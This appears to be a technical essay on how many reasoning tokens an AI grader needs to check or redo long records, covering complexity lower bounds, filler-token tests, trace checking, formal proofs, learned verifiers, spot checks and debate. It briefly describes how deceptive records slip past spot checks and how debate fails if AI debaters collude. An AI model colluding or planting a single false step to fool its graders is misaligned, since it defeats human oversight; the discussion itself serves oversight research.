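The BAPO allows for summaries, which the lower layers of a real network compute. GPT-5.2's reasoning tokens also grew roughly linearly on the three tasks with BAPO bounds. The BAPO's weak point is the assumption that a and b are small constants. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculates the bandwidth of an attention layer by multiplying the number of heads, their dimension and the bits per number. For Qwen-2.5-32B, an open-weight model, this is 40 × 128 × 16 = 81,920 bits at each position. Tomlinson and colleagues have to assume that a model can accurately use only a small fraction of that bandwidth.

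A second weakness of the BAPO model, which matters more for graders, is that it limits communication but not serial depth. A BAPO can recognise any regular language in one step by passing the state of the finite-state machine across the cut, and seven bits are enough for the 120 arrangements of five cups. Requiring the BAPO to be self-consistent does not change this, because it can still compute the state after each prefix from the state after a shorter one, for as many rounds as the input is long. A real transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot track the cups without a chain of thought unless TC0 equals NC1.

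The hard-attention model is the better guide when a grader must redo a run from start to finish. The BAPO model is more informative when a claim depends on facts from many parts of a record. Majority and reachability have linear bounds in both models, and together the two proofs make it more believable that these tasks need a linear number of tokens than either proof would alone.

### A bound from running time

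A more general argument does not depend on a special model of attention. If every algorithm for a problem takes time on the order of t(n), and one forward pass takes O(n²) time, then a chain must have at least about t(n)/n² tokens. With fewer tokens, running the transformer would be a faster algorithm. For example, a problem that needs n³ steps would take at least about n tokens. The formula holds only while the chain is no longer than the input, since later passes would otherwise take more than O(n²) time. Merrill and Sabharwal's time limit gives a stronger bound for the same problem, about n^1.5 tokens.

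As Tomlinson and colleagues point out, the argument proves that problems requiring arbitrarily many tokens exist, because the time hierarchy theorem guarantees problems with arbitrarily high running times. It also shows that NP-hard problems have no chains of polynomial length unless P equals NP. But it gives almost no useful bound for the tasks a grader is likely to meet, because hardly anyone has proved that a specific problem in P needs more than linear time, and with t(n) = n the formula gives a minimum of 1/n of a token.

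### Replacing the chain with filler

Having many tokens is enough only if the tokens also carry results. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for an already trained model. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that TC0 circuits of a given depth and polynomial size, which may use random bits, can reach for a given distribution of inputs. A procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times amounts to such a circuit, because stacking a constant number of constant-depth circuits gives another constant-depth circuit. The paper derives three theorems from this.

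Suppose someone replaces a model's reasoning chain with text that does not depend on it, such as dots, random tokens or a restatement of the question. The model's accuracy then cannot exceed the ceiling, according to the necessity theorem, because producing the new text and reading an answer from it takes only two shallow stages. This is true regardless of how long the original chain was or how the model was trained.

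The depth theorem concerns imitations of the chain. Let η be the average total variation distance between the chains the model writes and those a constant-depth circuit writes. This distance is 0 if the two write the same chains with the same probabilities and 1 if they have no chain in common. Then

accuracy − ceiling ≤ η.

For a model with 90% accuracy on a task with a ceiling of 2%, η must be at least 0.88, so no shallow procedure can write chains that resemble the model's. According to the locality theorem, a constant-depth circuit can read the answer from the finished chain as accurately as the model does, because the model does all the serial work while writing the chain and needs only one more pass to answer.

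These theorems matter only where the ceiling on accuracy is low. He and colleagues use a version of cup shuffling that allows 60 of the 120 arrangements, so a random guess is right one time in 60. The ceiling approaches 1/60 as the input grows if TC0 circuits fail on this task at every large enough length, which is a slightly stronger assumption than TC0 differing from NC1. Small transformers that had solved the task with a chain fell to about that accuracy when the researchers replaced the chain with filler.

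The highest accuracy a model can reach on parity in a single forward pass depends on its numerical precision. With logarithmic precision the limit is 100%, because TC0 circuits can count. Constant precision keeps the pass within AC0, which limits accuracy to barely above 50%. This lower limit doesn't rely on any unproved assumption.

Amiri and colleagues prove a similar result for hard attention, that a chain of filler tokens for parity must be longer than any polynomial in N. In an AC0 circuit, the average number of input bits that would change the output if flipped grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input length. For parity this number is N, so the filler has to make the input extremely long. A chain of 2^N + 2 tokens is enough, with one position for each possible input string, but for 100 bits that is about 10³⁰ tokens.

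A long response from a grader can be filler in this sense. If it restates the claim, adds general remarks about care and then gives a verdict, a shallow circuit could have produced nearly all of it, and the depth theorem limits the grader to little more than it could compute without reasoning tokens. A developer can test for this by replacing the grader's reasoning with filler and asking for the verdict again. If accuracy stays the same on records that require serial work, the reasoning was not contributing to it.

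### Where a fixed budget fails

Suppose a grader has the same budget of B tokens for every record. Under hard attention, once inputs are long enough, the grader fails on some of them for parity, majority, median, multiplication and reachability. Under the BAPO model, it fails in the same way for majority, triplet matching and reachability. These are worst-case results, and Amiri and colleagues leave average-case bounds to future work.

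None of the theorems gives a usable length at which a particular model fails. In the BAPO bound, setting a = b = 10 makes the denominator about 42 million, so the proof requires only one token for every 42 million input symbols. Nobody knows the right values of a and b for a deployed model. The constant c in the hard-attention proof grows even faster. With binary inputs, two heads per layer and the smallest possible value for a number the lemma leaves unspecified, c is 5 after one layer, 325 after two and more than 10¹⁰⁰ after three. The ceiling theorems hold for "sufficiently large" inputs. He and colleagues cannot remove this condition, because a big enough circuit can store every answer for any single input length.

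Kurtulush calculates an explicit length from a 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu. It covers ordinary decoder-only transformers and rests on no unproved assumption. Without a chain, an L-layer model cannot apply L functions in sequence if

H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of heads per layer, d their dimension and p the bits per number. For the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B, this guarantees failure only when the input length n reaches about 10^(10^34) tokens. The constants in all these proofs are probably far from the truth, and real models fail much earlier, but only experiments can show where.

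It is also unknown whether any natural task that ordinary computers solve quickly needs more than a linear number of tokens. A chain can simulate a Turing machine at one token per step, so proving that a task needs n² tokens would also prove that no Turing machine solves it in fewer than about n² steps. Amiri and colleagues note that such proofs have been extremely hard to find, even for NP-complete problems. Tomlinson and colleagues list superlinear bounds for self-consistent BAPOs as an open question. For reachability on an import graph with 10,000 modules and 30,000 imports, ignoring constants, the lower bound is 30,000 tokens, which fits under an output cap of 128,000, but their best method takes 100 million.

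## Checking a written record compared with redoing the computation

The lower bounds for parity, majority and reachability no longer apply when the record also contains the intermediate results. In the parity example, if each log entry also shows the resulting setting, the grader only has to compare each entry with the one before. Even a hard-attention transformer can make all the comparisons in one pass, because each position needs to look at only one neighbour.

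### The trace of a short loop

A program with some memory shows what the comparisons have to cover. This one keeps a list of three numbers and an index i, which determines the number it changes next:

```
a = [2, 0, 1]
i = 0
repeat 6 times:
    a[i] = a[i] + 5
    i = remainder of a[i] divided by 3
```

A log of the changes looks like this:

| Step | i | Reads | Writes | Next i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
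| 1 | 0 | a[0] = 2 | a[0] = 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | a[1] = 0 | a[1] = 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | a[2] = 1 | a[2] = 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | a[0] = 7 | a[0] = 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | a[0] = 12 | a[0] = 17 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | a[2] = 6 | a[2] = 11 | 2 |

The claimed result is the list [17, 5, 11]. Besides comparing the first line with the starting values and the result with the last write to each cell, a grader has to check three things on every line:

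- Arithmetic: the value written is the value read plus 5, and the next i is the right remainder.
- Order: the line's i is the "next i" of the line before.
- Memory: the value read is the one that the latest earlier write put in that cell, or the starting value if there was no write.

The memory rule is harder to check than the others. Suppose line 5 showed a read of 7, a write of 12 and a next i of 0. The arithmetic and the order would be correct, and line 1 did write 7 to a[0]. The only error would be that line 4 had since replaced the 7 with a 12.

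A full trace avoids this problem by repeating the whole list on every line. Line 5 then shows [12, 5, 6] turning into [17, 5, 6], and the grader only has to compare neighbouring lines and check that nothing else changed. But for a run of 10,000 steps with 1,000 variables, the trace contains ten million values.

A log of changes is much shorter than a record of the full state at every step, but a read can depend on any earlier line. If each line names the lines it uses, one lookup per value is enough when each name gets its value only once, as in a list of circuit gate values or a proof in which step 40 cites steps 12 and 31. If later lines can overwrite earlier values, a lookup confirms that line 1 wrote 7 to a[0] but doesn't show whether another line changed a[0] before the read.

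A second copy of the log, sorted by cell and then by step, solves this. For a[0] it lists steps 1, 4 and 5, and each read must match the write in the entry just above it. If every line records its position in the sorted copy, and every sorted entry records its line number, a fixed number of lookups per line is enough to check that nothing is missing or out of order. The record becomes about twice as long. A transformer might manage without the sorted copy, since one attention head in Merrill and Sabharwal's Turing machine simulation finds the most recent write to a cell, but it would need the same high numerical precision.

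### Why the depth stays constant

Let Cₜ be 1 if line t passes all its checks and 0 otherwise. The verdict on a run of T steps is

C₁ AND C₂ AND … AND C_T.

None of these values depends on another, so a circuit can compute them in parallel. If each takes depth d, the verdict takes depth d + 1, because one AND gate can combine them all. A longer run needs more gates, but the depth stays the same.

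The difference between checking and redoing is largest for tasks that seem inherently serial, such as iterated squaring with a very large modulus. Multiplication and division are in TC0, as He and colleagues note in their overview of circuit classes, so checking one squaring takes constant depth. Checking a trace of a million squarings also takes constant depth, because the steps can be checked in parallel.

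He and colleagues apply this reasoning to process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They argue that such a model can check a chain in one pass only if each step is a shallow consequence of the input and a bounded number of earlier steps. They make this argument in the paper's discussion and do not prove it as a theorem. The circuit argument follows directly from the definitions, but it applies to circuits rather than transformers. A TC0 circuit can simulate a transformer's pass, but nobody has shown that a transformer can simulate every TC0 circuit.

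A transformer that can write a correct chain of thought for a task could, with a few extra layers, check a finished chain in one pass. Given the chain as input, it computes at every position the token it would have written next, and the extra layers could compare these tokens with the ones in the record. For example, Li and colleagues' circuit simulation writes T gate values in T passes and could check them in one. This is an inference from their construction, not a result they state. It also covers only records in exactly the format that the network would produce.

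In principle, a grader can check a full trace without any reasoning tokens. A deployed model probably does better if it writes something about each step. At c tokens for each of T steps, the total is c·T, which grows as fast as the work of redoing the run. Unlike recomputation, checking can still be split among separate graders working on different steps at the same time, and its mistakes don't spread. A grader that misjudges step 300 still checks step 301 against the values in the record, whereas a wrong value at step 300 of a recomputation usually makes the later values wrong.

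### When the record leaves steps out

If the record contains only a program and its output, the grader usually has to recompute the result. He and colleagues argue that any shallow verifier for a conclusion stated without its steps would also give a shallow solver. For the five shuffled cups, the solver could run the verifier on all 120 possible final arrangements in parallel and keep the one it accepts.

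This argument only works if there are few enough possible answers to try them all. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the only assignment of true and false that satisfies a logical formula, where there are too many possible assignments to try. A grader can check a proposed assignment by going through the formula's clauses, each of which is a local check. Finding the assignment takes more than polynomial time, even for randomised algorithms, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. A result given without its reasoning can therefore take little computation to check if the result itself is enough to show that it is correct.

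A record can also give only some of the states. Suppose it shows the state after every 100th step of a 10,000-step run. The grader still has to redo all 10,000 steps, so the record saves no tokens. But the longest chain of dependent steps falls from 10,000 to 100, because a hundred separate calls can each redo the 100 steps between one recorded state and the next.

In an informal proof, "clearly" can stand for one line of algebra or for a lemma that takes pages to prove. *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) reports that in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, even the most obvious steps have to be explicit, and simple proofs that rely on the reader become long and tedious. It also says that leaving such steps out can lead to subtle mistakes that mathematicians take years or decades to notice. A grader that accepts every "clearly"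 without checking it may therefore miss the steps where mistakes are likely.

### The de Bruijn factor

Formal proofs provide a way to measure how much an informal proof leaves out. N.G. de Bruijn, whose Automath project translated mathematics into a computer-checkable language, reported that the translation was perhaps 10 or 20 times as long as the original, and found that this factor stayed constant through a book. In *The De Bruijn Factor* (2000), Wiedijk named the ratio of formal to informal length after him. Wiedijk compressed both files before comparing them so that long variable names and blank space would count for little.

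Wiedijk's web page *The "de Bruijn factor"*, last updated in 2012, lists ten measurements of the factor between 0.44 and 8.8, six of them between 3.1 and 4.1. The Zulip Chat Archive (2020), a record of discussions among Lean users, includes an informal measurement of one proof that took 1,159 compressed bytes in the original and 5,931 in Lean, a factor of about 5.1. In *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026) produced a formal text slightly smaller than the original paper, but they call a factor of 4 more typical and say that 10 is not unusual.

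| Original | Proof system | De Bruijn factor |
|---|---|---|
| One page of number theory | HOL | 0.44 |
| A paper on a case of the union-closed conjecture | Isabelle/HOL | just below 1 |
| Landau's book on the foundations of arithmetic | Automath | 3.7 |
| Four pages on continuous lattices | Mizar | 4.1 |
| A proof of the sensitivity conjecture | Lean | 5.1 |
| One page of topological analysis | HOL | 8.8 |

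A grader that writes out the missing steps has to generate every token in them, so the ratio of uncompressed sizes is probably a better guide to how many tokens it will use. In the three cases in Wiedijk's paper, that ratio is 3.9, 4.6 and 6.7. At those rates, a 50,000-token proof would expand to between 195,000 and 335,000 tokens, well over an output cap of 128,000.

This estimate could be too high, because a grader that knows some algebra may need only a few words for a step that takes 40 lines of Lean. It could also be too low, because formal proofs leave things out as well. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson attribute their low factor partly to good automation and partly to earlier formal work they could build on. One key fact takes a single line of proof because Isabelle searches for the derivation automatically whenever someone runs the check. Their comparison is also loose, since the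 original paper includes a literature review and 53 of the 240 formal lines prove things that the paper leaves out. Wiedijk also suspects a selection effect, because people seem to choose texts that suit their system.

The growth in length also varies widely within a single project. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), about 240 lines of a detailed mathematical plan became about 650 lines of Lean. A four-line proof grew to 40 lines and a ten-line sketch to a 70-line file, while one argument about separating blocks of a tensor took more than 800 lines. Algebraic arguments usually grew by a small factor, but some spectral arguments grew tenfold because they needed new lemmas. *FormaTheoria* (2026) reports an even wider spread in a project on the classification of finite simple groups, where two one-page sections took 5,034 and 103,572 lines of Lean, including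 library code.

Counting statements gives a similar result. The proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture has about 13,000 words and 17 labelled results, according to *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026). Including numbered formulas and prose definitions, it has about 100 statements, while the Lean version has at least 910 declarations. A token budget based on page count will therefore often be far too large or too small for an individual proof.

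Even when a formal proof is complete, a grader still has to check that the theorem it states is the one in the paper. Lean confirms only that the steps prove the theorem as written. In the tensor network project, several valid proofs had statements that no longer matched the intended ones, and the project relied on human reviewers to catch them.

### Learning to check steps

Lean applies fixed rules, while a language model has to learn from examples which steps are valid. The 2025 paper on learning verifiers and its sequel, *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), study how many examples this takes and which mistakes are unavoidable during learning. Both treat a checker as a function that receives a problem and the steps so far, and outputs YES if the last step is a valid inference from the rest. To grade a solution, one runs the checker on the first step, then on the first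 two, and so on, until it outputs NO, which marks the faulty step.

The papers assume that a perfect checker exists in some class H of candidates, and that the problem and the earlier steps are enough to judge each step. They call this checking "locally", but the condition is weaker than for the local checks described above, because the checker may read everything that came before. The theorems count examples and mistakes rather than tokens, so they don't measure how much work each step takes. A series of valid steps may also not reach the claimed result, so a grader has to check separately that the last step is that result.

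In the simplest setting, the developer has a random sample of solutions, each labelled with its first faulty step. A checker that errs on a share ε of solutions has at most a (1 − ε)ᵐ chance of getting m random ones right. By adding up this chance over all the candidates, Balcan and colleagues show that

m = (1/ε)·(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough to rule out every such checker with probability at least 1 − δ. With 2¹⁰⁰ candidates and ε = δ = 1%, this is about 7,400 solutions. The length of the solutions doesn't appear in the formula. In a similar bound for infinite classes, it enters only through its logarithm.

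This guarantee covers only solutions from the same source as the sample. A model that revises a step after it fails the check may produce a solution unlike anything the checker learned from. The 2025 paper therefore also considers checkers that must reject every faulty solution, wherever it comes from, on most problems. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the developer has all of them, about the same number of examples is enough.

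If there are many correct solutions and the developer sees only one per problem, the number of examples needed can be proportional to |H|, the number of candidate checkers. For 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, even 3 × 10²⁹ examples might not be enough to learn a checker that rejects all faulty solutions and accepts half of the correct ones. But this result relies on an artificial class in which each candidate rejects its own group of solutions and accepts all others, so examples from one group give no information about the rest. If the candidates differ only in which of n axioms they allow, the developer can use a checker that allows only the axioms found in the correct example solutions, and the number of examples needed is proportional to n.

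*Verify to Amplify* allows solutions to arrive in any order, possibly in response to earlier verdicts, rather than sampling them at random. After each verdict, the checker learns where the first fault was. The checker makes a soundness mistake if it places the first fault too late or misses it, and a completeness mistake if it places it too early. These correspond to misses and false alarms, except that a completeness mistake can occur even when the overall verdict is right. For example, a checker that rejects a solution at step 5 when the first fault is at step 9 correctly judges the solution faulty but puts the fault in the wrong place.

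A majority vote among the remaining candidates makes at most log₂ |H| mistakes, or ten for 1,024 candidates, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. A checker that must never make a soundness mistake can accept a step only when all remaining candidates accept it, and in the worst case it makes 1,023 mistakes. In that worst case, each candidate rejects just one solution, so a checker allowed one soundness mistake can accept everything until it accepts a faulty solution, which identifies the correct candidate. Balcan and colleagues show that with k soundness mistakes allowed, the total number of mistakes is at most on the order of |H|^(1/(k+1)).

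A good step checker also helps a model write solutions. If a model finds a correct next step half the time, its chance of getting 100 steps right in a row is about 10⁻³⁰. If it can retry each step until a perfect checker accepts, it needs 200 attempts on average to complete all 100 steps. With a learned checker, the probability of a wrong solution is at most the checker's soundness error, and false alarms mainly make the system answer "I don't know". This assumes that every correct partial solution has a correct next step the model can find, so the checker has to reject valid steps that lead to dead ends.

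Such a checker can perform poorly if it is trained only on sessions with an expert. An expert never raises a false alarm, so these sessions contain no examples of how the model behaves after one. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which the model tends to propose a particular bad step after a false alarm, and a checker trained this way often accepts it. Training on sessions that use the checker's own verdicts avoids this problem.

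All these guarantees depend on H containing a perfect checker. For proofs in ordinary language, nobody knows whether any setting of a network's weights produces one.

### Checking without reading everything

A grader with a small token budget could check a random selection of steps. If a record has T steps and exactly one is faulty, checking k random steps finds the fault with probability k/T. With 10,000 steps and 20 tokens per check, a grader with 10,000 tokens can check 500 steps and has a 5% chance of finding the fault. A 95% chance would require checking 9,500 steps. Spot checks work much better when there are many faults. If 100 of the 10,000 steps are faulty, 300 random checks find at least one about 95% of the time. Spot checks therefore suit careless work better than deliberate deception, which needs only one false step to reach a false result, as in the squaring trace with 851 in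 place of 841.

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is written so that a single fault shows up in many places. A simple code illustrates this by replacing three bits x, y and z with the parity of every subset of them, including the empty one, which makes eight bits. Changing x changes the parity of the four subsets that contain it. The lists for any two different originals differ in exactly half of their places, so comparing one random place reveals the difference half the time. But the list for T bits has 2ᵀ entries, which is infeasible for long records.

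The PCP theorem, which Arora, Safra and others proved in 1992, needs proofs of only polynomial length. Its algebraic codes also let the checker test whether the encoded steps follow the rules. The checker reads a constant number of bits at random places. It always accepts a properly encoded proof of a true statement, and it rejects any purported proof of a false statement at least half the time. Repeating the check twenty times reduces the chance of accepting a false statement to less than one in a million.

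However, writing the encoded proof requires a complete formal proof with no gaps. The encoding also turns the rules for a valid step into equations, and nobody has equations for a question like "was this command safe to run?" Where the rules are exact enough, an ordinary program can usually check the whole trace without a language model.

Debate works with ordinary records, but it needs two capable models besides the grader. Suppose debater A claims that the squaring program ends at 801 after eight steps, and debater B claims 521. The grader asks both for the value after step 4, and they agree on 721. The grader then asks about step 6, where A gives 201 and B gives 281, and step 5, where A gives 851 and B gives 841. Only step 5 is now in dispute, so the grader squares 721, gets 519,841, which ends in 841, and decides for B. Each question halves the disputed stretch, so 10,000 steps take 14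 questions and a million steps take 20, followed by one local check.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too complex to judge directly. In their theoretical model, the honest debater might need exponentially many computation steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. The disputed computation may include human judgements, such as whether a command was safe, and the judge has to consult a human only a constant number of times. If the judgements are random, the guarantee requires that small changes in their probabilities change the result only slightly.

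Debate reduces the grader's work to a few short questions, but the debaters still have to work through the run, so the total amount of computation does not fall. The method fails if both debaters are dishonest or collude, or if the grader gets the last step wrong. When the state is too large to write out, the debaters have to point to the memory cell they disagree about.

Halving the dispute also requires the honest debater to know which half contains the fault. In a long informal argument, it may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the false step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras address this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) by having one debater break the claim into smaller claims and the other estimate how likely each is to be true. An honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, as long as small errors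 in the estimates don't change the conclusion. This condition seems hard to meet for long proofs, because one false step among thousands can make the conclusion false, and small errors in thousands of estimates can add up to a large one.

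## Experiments on tasks whose length can be varied

The lower bounds do not determine how many tokens a real model uses on an input of a given length. Most benchmarks are little help, because each question has a fixed length. Researchers instead use artificial tasks that a program can generate at any length, together with the correct answers. They can then double the input length and measure how the token count and accuracy change.

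Nearly all of these experiments test redoing rather than checking, because the model gets no intermediate states.

### Tokens used and tokens needed

Tomlinson and colleagues tested models on the three tasks for which they had proved linear lower bounds: majority, triplet matching and reachability. They used inputs of size 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 and 101, with 250 "yes" and 250 "no" cases at each size, and made the cases hard to guess. A majority list of 101 bits has either 51 ones or 50, so a rough estimate is not enough. In triplet matching, suppose two numbers in the list have to add up to 4 modulo 11. The pairs that work are 0 and 4, 1 and 3, 5 and 10, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8. A "no" list takes only one number from each pair, for example 0, 3, 5, 9 and 7.

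With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell quickly to chance as the inputs grew. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, its accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the length of the input. A model might write more about a longer input even when it doesn't need to, so the researchers also ran three control tasks that a BAPO can do in one step, including finding the largest number in a list. The model used far fewer tokens on these tasks, and the number often levelled off as the inputs grew.

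Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and on triplet matching at size 101, or 80 to 90 tokens per item. Even with that many tokens, its accuracy on majority dropped to about 75% on the larger inputs.

To find out how many tokens the tasks need, Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to write its working in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. With 50 or 100 words, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With 200 words, it was nearly perfect on triplet matching and reachability even at size 101. Majority gives no such comparison because the model often refused to count step by step. At three-quarters of a word per token, 200 words is about 270 tokens, or fewer than three per item. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since working full of numbers takes more tokens per word. Gemini still used roughly 30 times as many on triplet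 matching. In their summary for the machine learning conference ICML, Tomlinson and colleagues say that today's models often use far more tokens than necessary.

The number of tokens a model uses by default is therefore a poor estimate of how many a task requires. A developer could probably cut a grader's reasoning substantially without losing accuracy, but a fixed limit would still fail on longer inputs. If token use stayed proportional to length, a list of 10,000 items would take about 26,000 tokens at the 200-word rate and 800,000 to 900,000 at Gemini's rate. Only the lower figure fits under an output cap of 128,000 tokens. Both figures are extrapolations to a list a hundred times as long as the longest in the experiment.

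Individual questions may also need a minimum number of tokens. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) gave several models the same maths questions with 31 different instructions, such as "be concise", "only use numbers or equations" and "use at most k words". On one set of questions, GPT-4o got 81% right with an average of 586 tokens when it reasoned step by step. When told not to use proper grammar, it got 79% right with 189 tokens, and when told to give only the answer, it got 42% right with 10.

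Lee and colleagues propose that each question has a "token complexity" for each model, a threshold number of tokens in the chain of thought. The model answers correctly if its chain has at least that many tokens and incorrectly if it has fewer. For one question, the threshold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 53 tokens, and the results for all but two of the 31 instructions fitted the rule. Across models and question sets, the best threshold for each question correctly classified 90% to 97% of the answers as right or wrong.

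That figure overstates the evidence. The researchers chose each threshold after seeing all 31 results, and any question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong fits the rule automatically. The question sets also have no length parameter, so the thresholds can't show how the minimum grows with length. Still, the large gap between 10 and 189 tokens and the small one between 189 and 586 are consistent with Tomlinson and colleagues' finding that some written reasoning is necessary but much of what models write is not.

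### How many steps a chain can skip

Researchers who train small transformers from scratch can choose what the chain of thought contains. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of strings of up to 500 bits, using either the full chain of running parities or a shortened chain that kept only every k-th entry. Training succeeded up to about k = 3, so 100 tokens were enough for 300 bits. The chain shrinks only by a constant factor, as the linear lower bound for hard attention would suggest.

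Chains for other tasks could not be shortened as much. For the median of a list, the complete chain always worked, but training could fail when the chain left out every second number. Full chains also solved reachability on graphs of 5 to 35 nodes, while models without a chain did no better than chance on all but very small graphs. When models multiplied without a chain, their errors were concentrated in the middle digits of the product, which depend on the most input digits and are the subject of the lower bound for multiplication.

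The group word problem, the version of cup shuffling with 60 arrangements, allowed no shortening. He and colleagues trained small transformers to write T arrangements, at regular intervals, for an input of n shuffles. Models with T = n got every case right, while those with any smaller T did no better than guessing. One likely reason is that skipping entries requires the network to learn far more cases in the word problem than in parity. Skipping two entries in a parity chain means combining the last parity with three new bits, which gives 16 cases, while skipping one entry in the word problem means combining three arrangements, which gives 60³ = 216,000.

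However, the same paper contains evidence that a shorter chain might be possible. He and colleagues also trained models without a chain, using the correct arrangement at every position as the training signal. In a single pass, two-layer models tracked the arrangement correctly for about 8 shuffles, four-layer models for about 30 and eight-layer models for about 110. If four layers can combine 30 shuffles in one pass, they should also be able to produce a chain that skips every second arrangement. The result for T < n may therefore reflect what the network learned in training rather than what it could represent.

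A general-purpose language model needs far more than one token per shuffle. He and colleagues described the word problem in ordinary language to the open-weight Qwen3 models. They presented each shuffle as a rotation of an object, and the prompt listed the orientation each rotation produces from every starting orientation. When the researchers cut off the reasoning after a set number of tokens, it helped only if the limit was at least 512 tokens, or 128 per step for an input of four rotations. With its full reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 62% of the time on four rotations and 29% on eight. On longer inputs, none of the models exceeded 7.5%. If errors were independent, 62% over four steps would mean an error rate of about 11% per step, which is very high for looking up an entry in a list.

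Mirtaheri and colleagues varied both the length and the number of chains on their graph connectivity task, and found that splitting the tokens among several short chains was a poor substitute for one long chain. For a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, making up for a small cut in chain length took a large increase in the number of chains, within a certain range of lengths. On graphs made of two separate paths, majority voting was ineffective until the chains reached a minimum length, as their query model had predicted. When they trained a model on connectivity with reinforcement learning, its chains gradually grew longer without anyone setting the length.

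### Long runs of simple steps

The Qwen3 result leaves open how far a stronger model gets when each step is easy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of many five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word and must add its number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −40, the totals after these two words are 12 and −28. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge, so a failure must come from carrying out the steps.

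Nearly all the models got the first total right when they had to answer immediately. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best in this test, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, even though the researchers did not count a turn as wrong merely because it started from a wrong total.

Accuracy could have fallen because the text had become too long or because the model was reacting to its own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors rose, their accuracy at that turn fell, and using a larger model did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A plausible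 explanation is that language models learn to continue text in the way it began, and text full of errors usually continues with more errors.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers. Removing the history also helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. The result may matter for a grader that judges a long record one step at a time in a single conversation, since early misjudgements could lead to more. The experiment tested only running totals and the model's own errors, so it does not show whether mistakes written by another model have the same effect.

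Sinha and colleagues then gave the models many words in a single turn and searched for the largest number of words they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning tokens, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six. Reasoning models did far better. The last column below is the per-step error rate e for which (1 − e)ᴷ = 0.8, where K is the number of steps. This formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one.

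| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four models date from 2025, so the absolute numbers are probably out of date. The large spread between the models is more informative. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely gets a single addition wrong, so a short test would hardly distinguish the four models, while a test of 500 steps separates GPT-5 from the rest.

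The table may also overstate the models' ability to carry out long tasks. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a model can add the numbers in groups and combine the results. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task is parallelizable in theory and suggest more serial tasks for future tests. A model that can add 2,000 numbers may fail after far fewer steps on a program in which each value determines the next instruction.

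### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a more serial task. The aim is to move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks, 255 for eight and 1,048,575 for twenty. A few lines of code can produce this solution, so the puzzle mainly tests whether a model can follow a procedure for a long time.

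*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, made this kind of experiment well known in AI research. It compares models with and without long reasoning on four puzzles of adjustable size. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The paper concludes that reasoning delays the collapse but that reasoning models "ultimately encounter the same fundamental limitations". On the Tower of Hanoi, the models did well up to five or six disks and failed almost completely at eight.

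A short reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argues that these results don't support claims about fundamental limits on reasoning. (One of its co-authors credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) According to the reply, the tests confused the ability to reason with limits on output, and the automatic scoring didn't account for some puzzles being impossible to solve. It recommends accepting solutions in several forms, such as a short program that prints the moves, so that a model can show it understands the method without carrying out every step.

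The objection about output is clearly right for large puzzles. If a move such as "disk 3 from peg 0 to peg 2" takes ten tokens in a compact notation, an output cap of 128,000 tokens leaves room for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk solution but not for the 16,383 moves of a 14-disk one, even without any reasoning. But the cap cannot directly explain a failure with eight disks, because those moves take only about 2,550 tokens.

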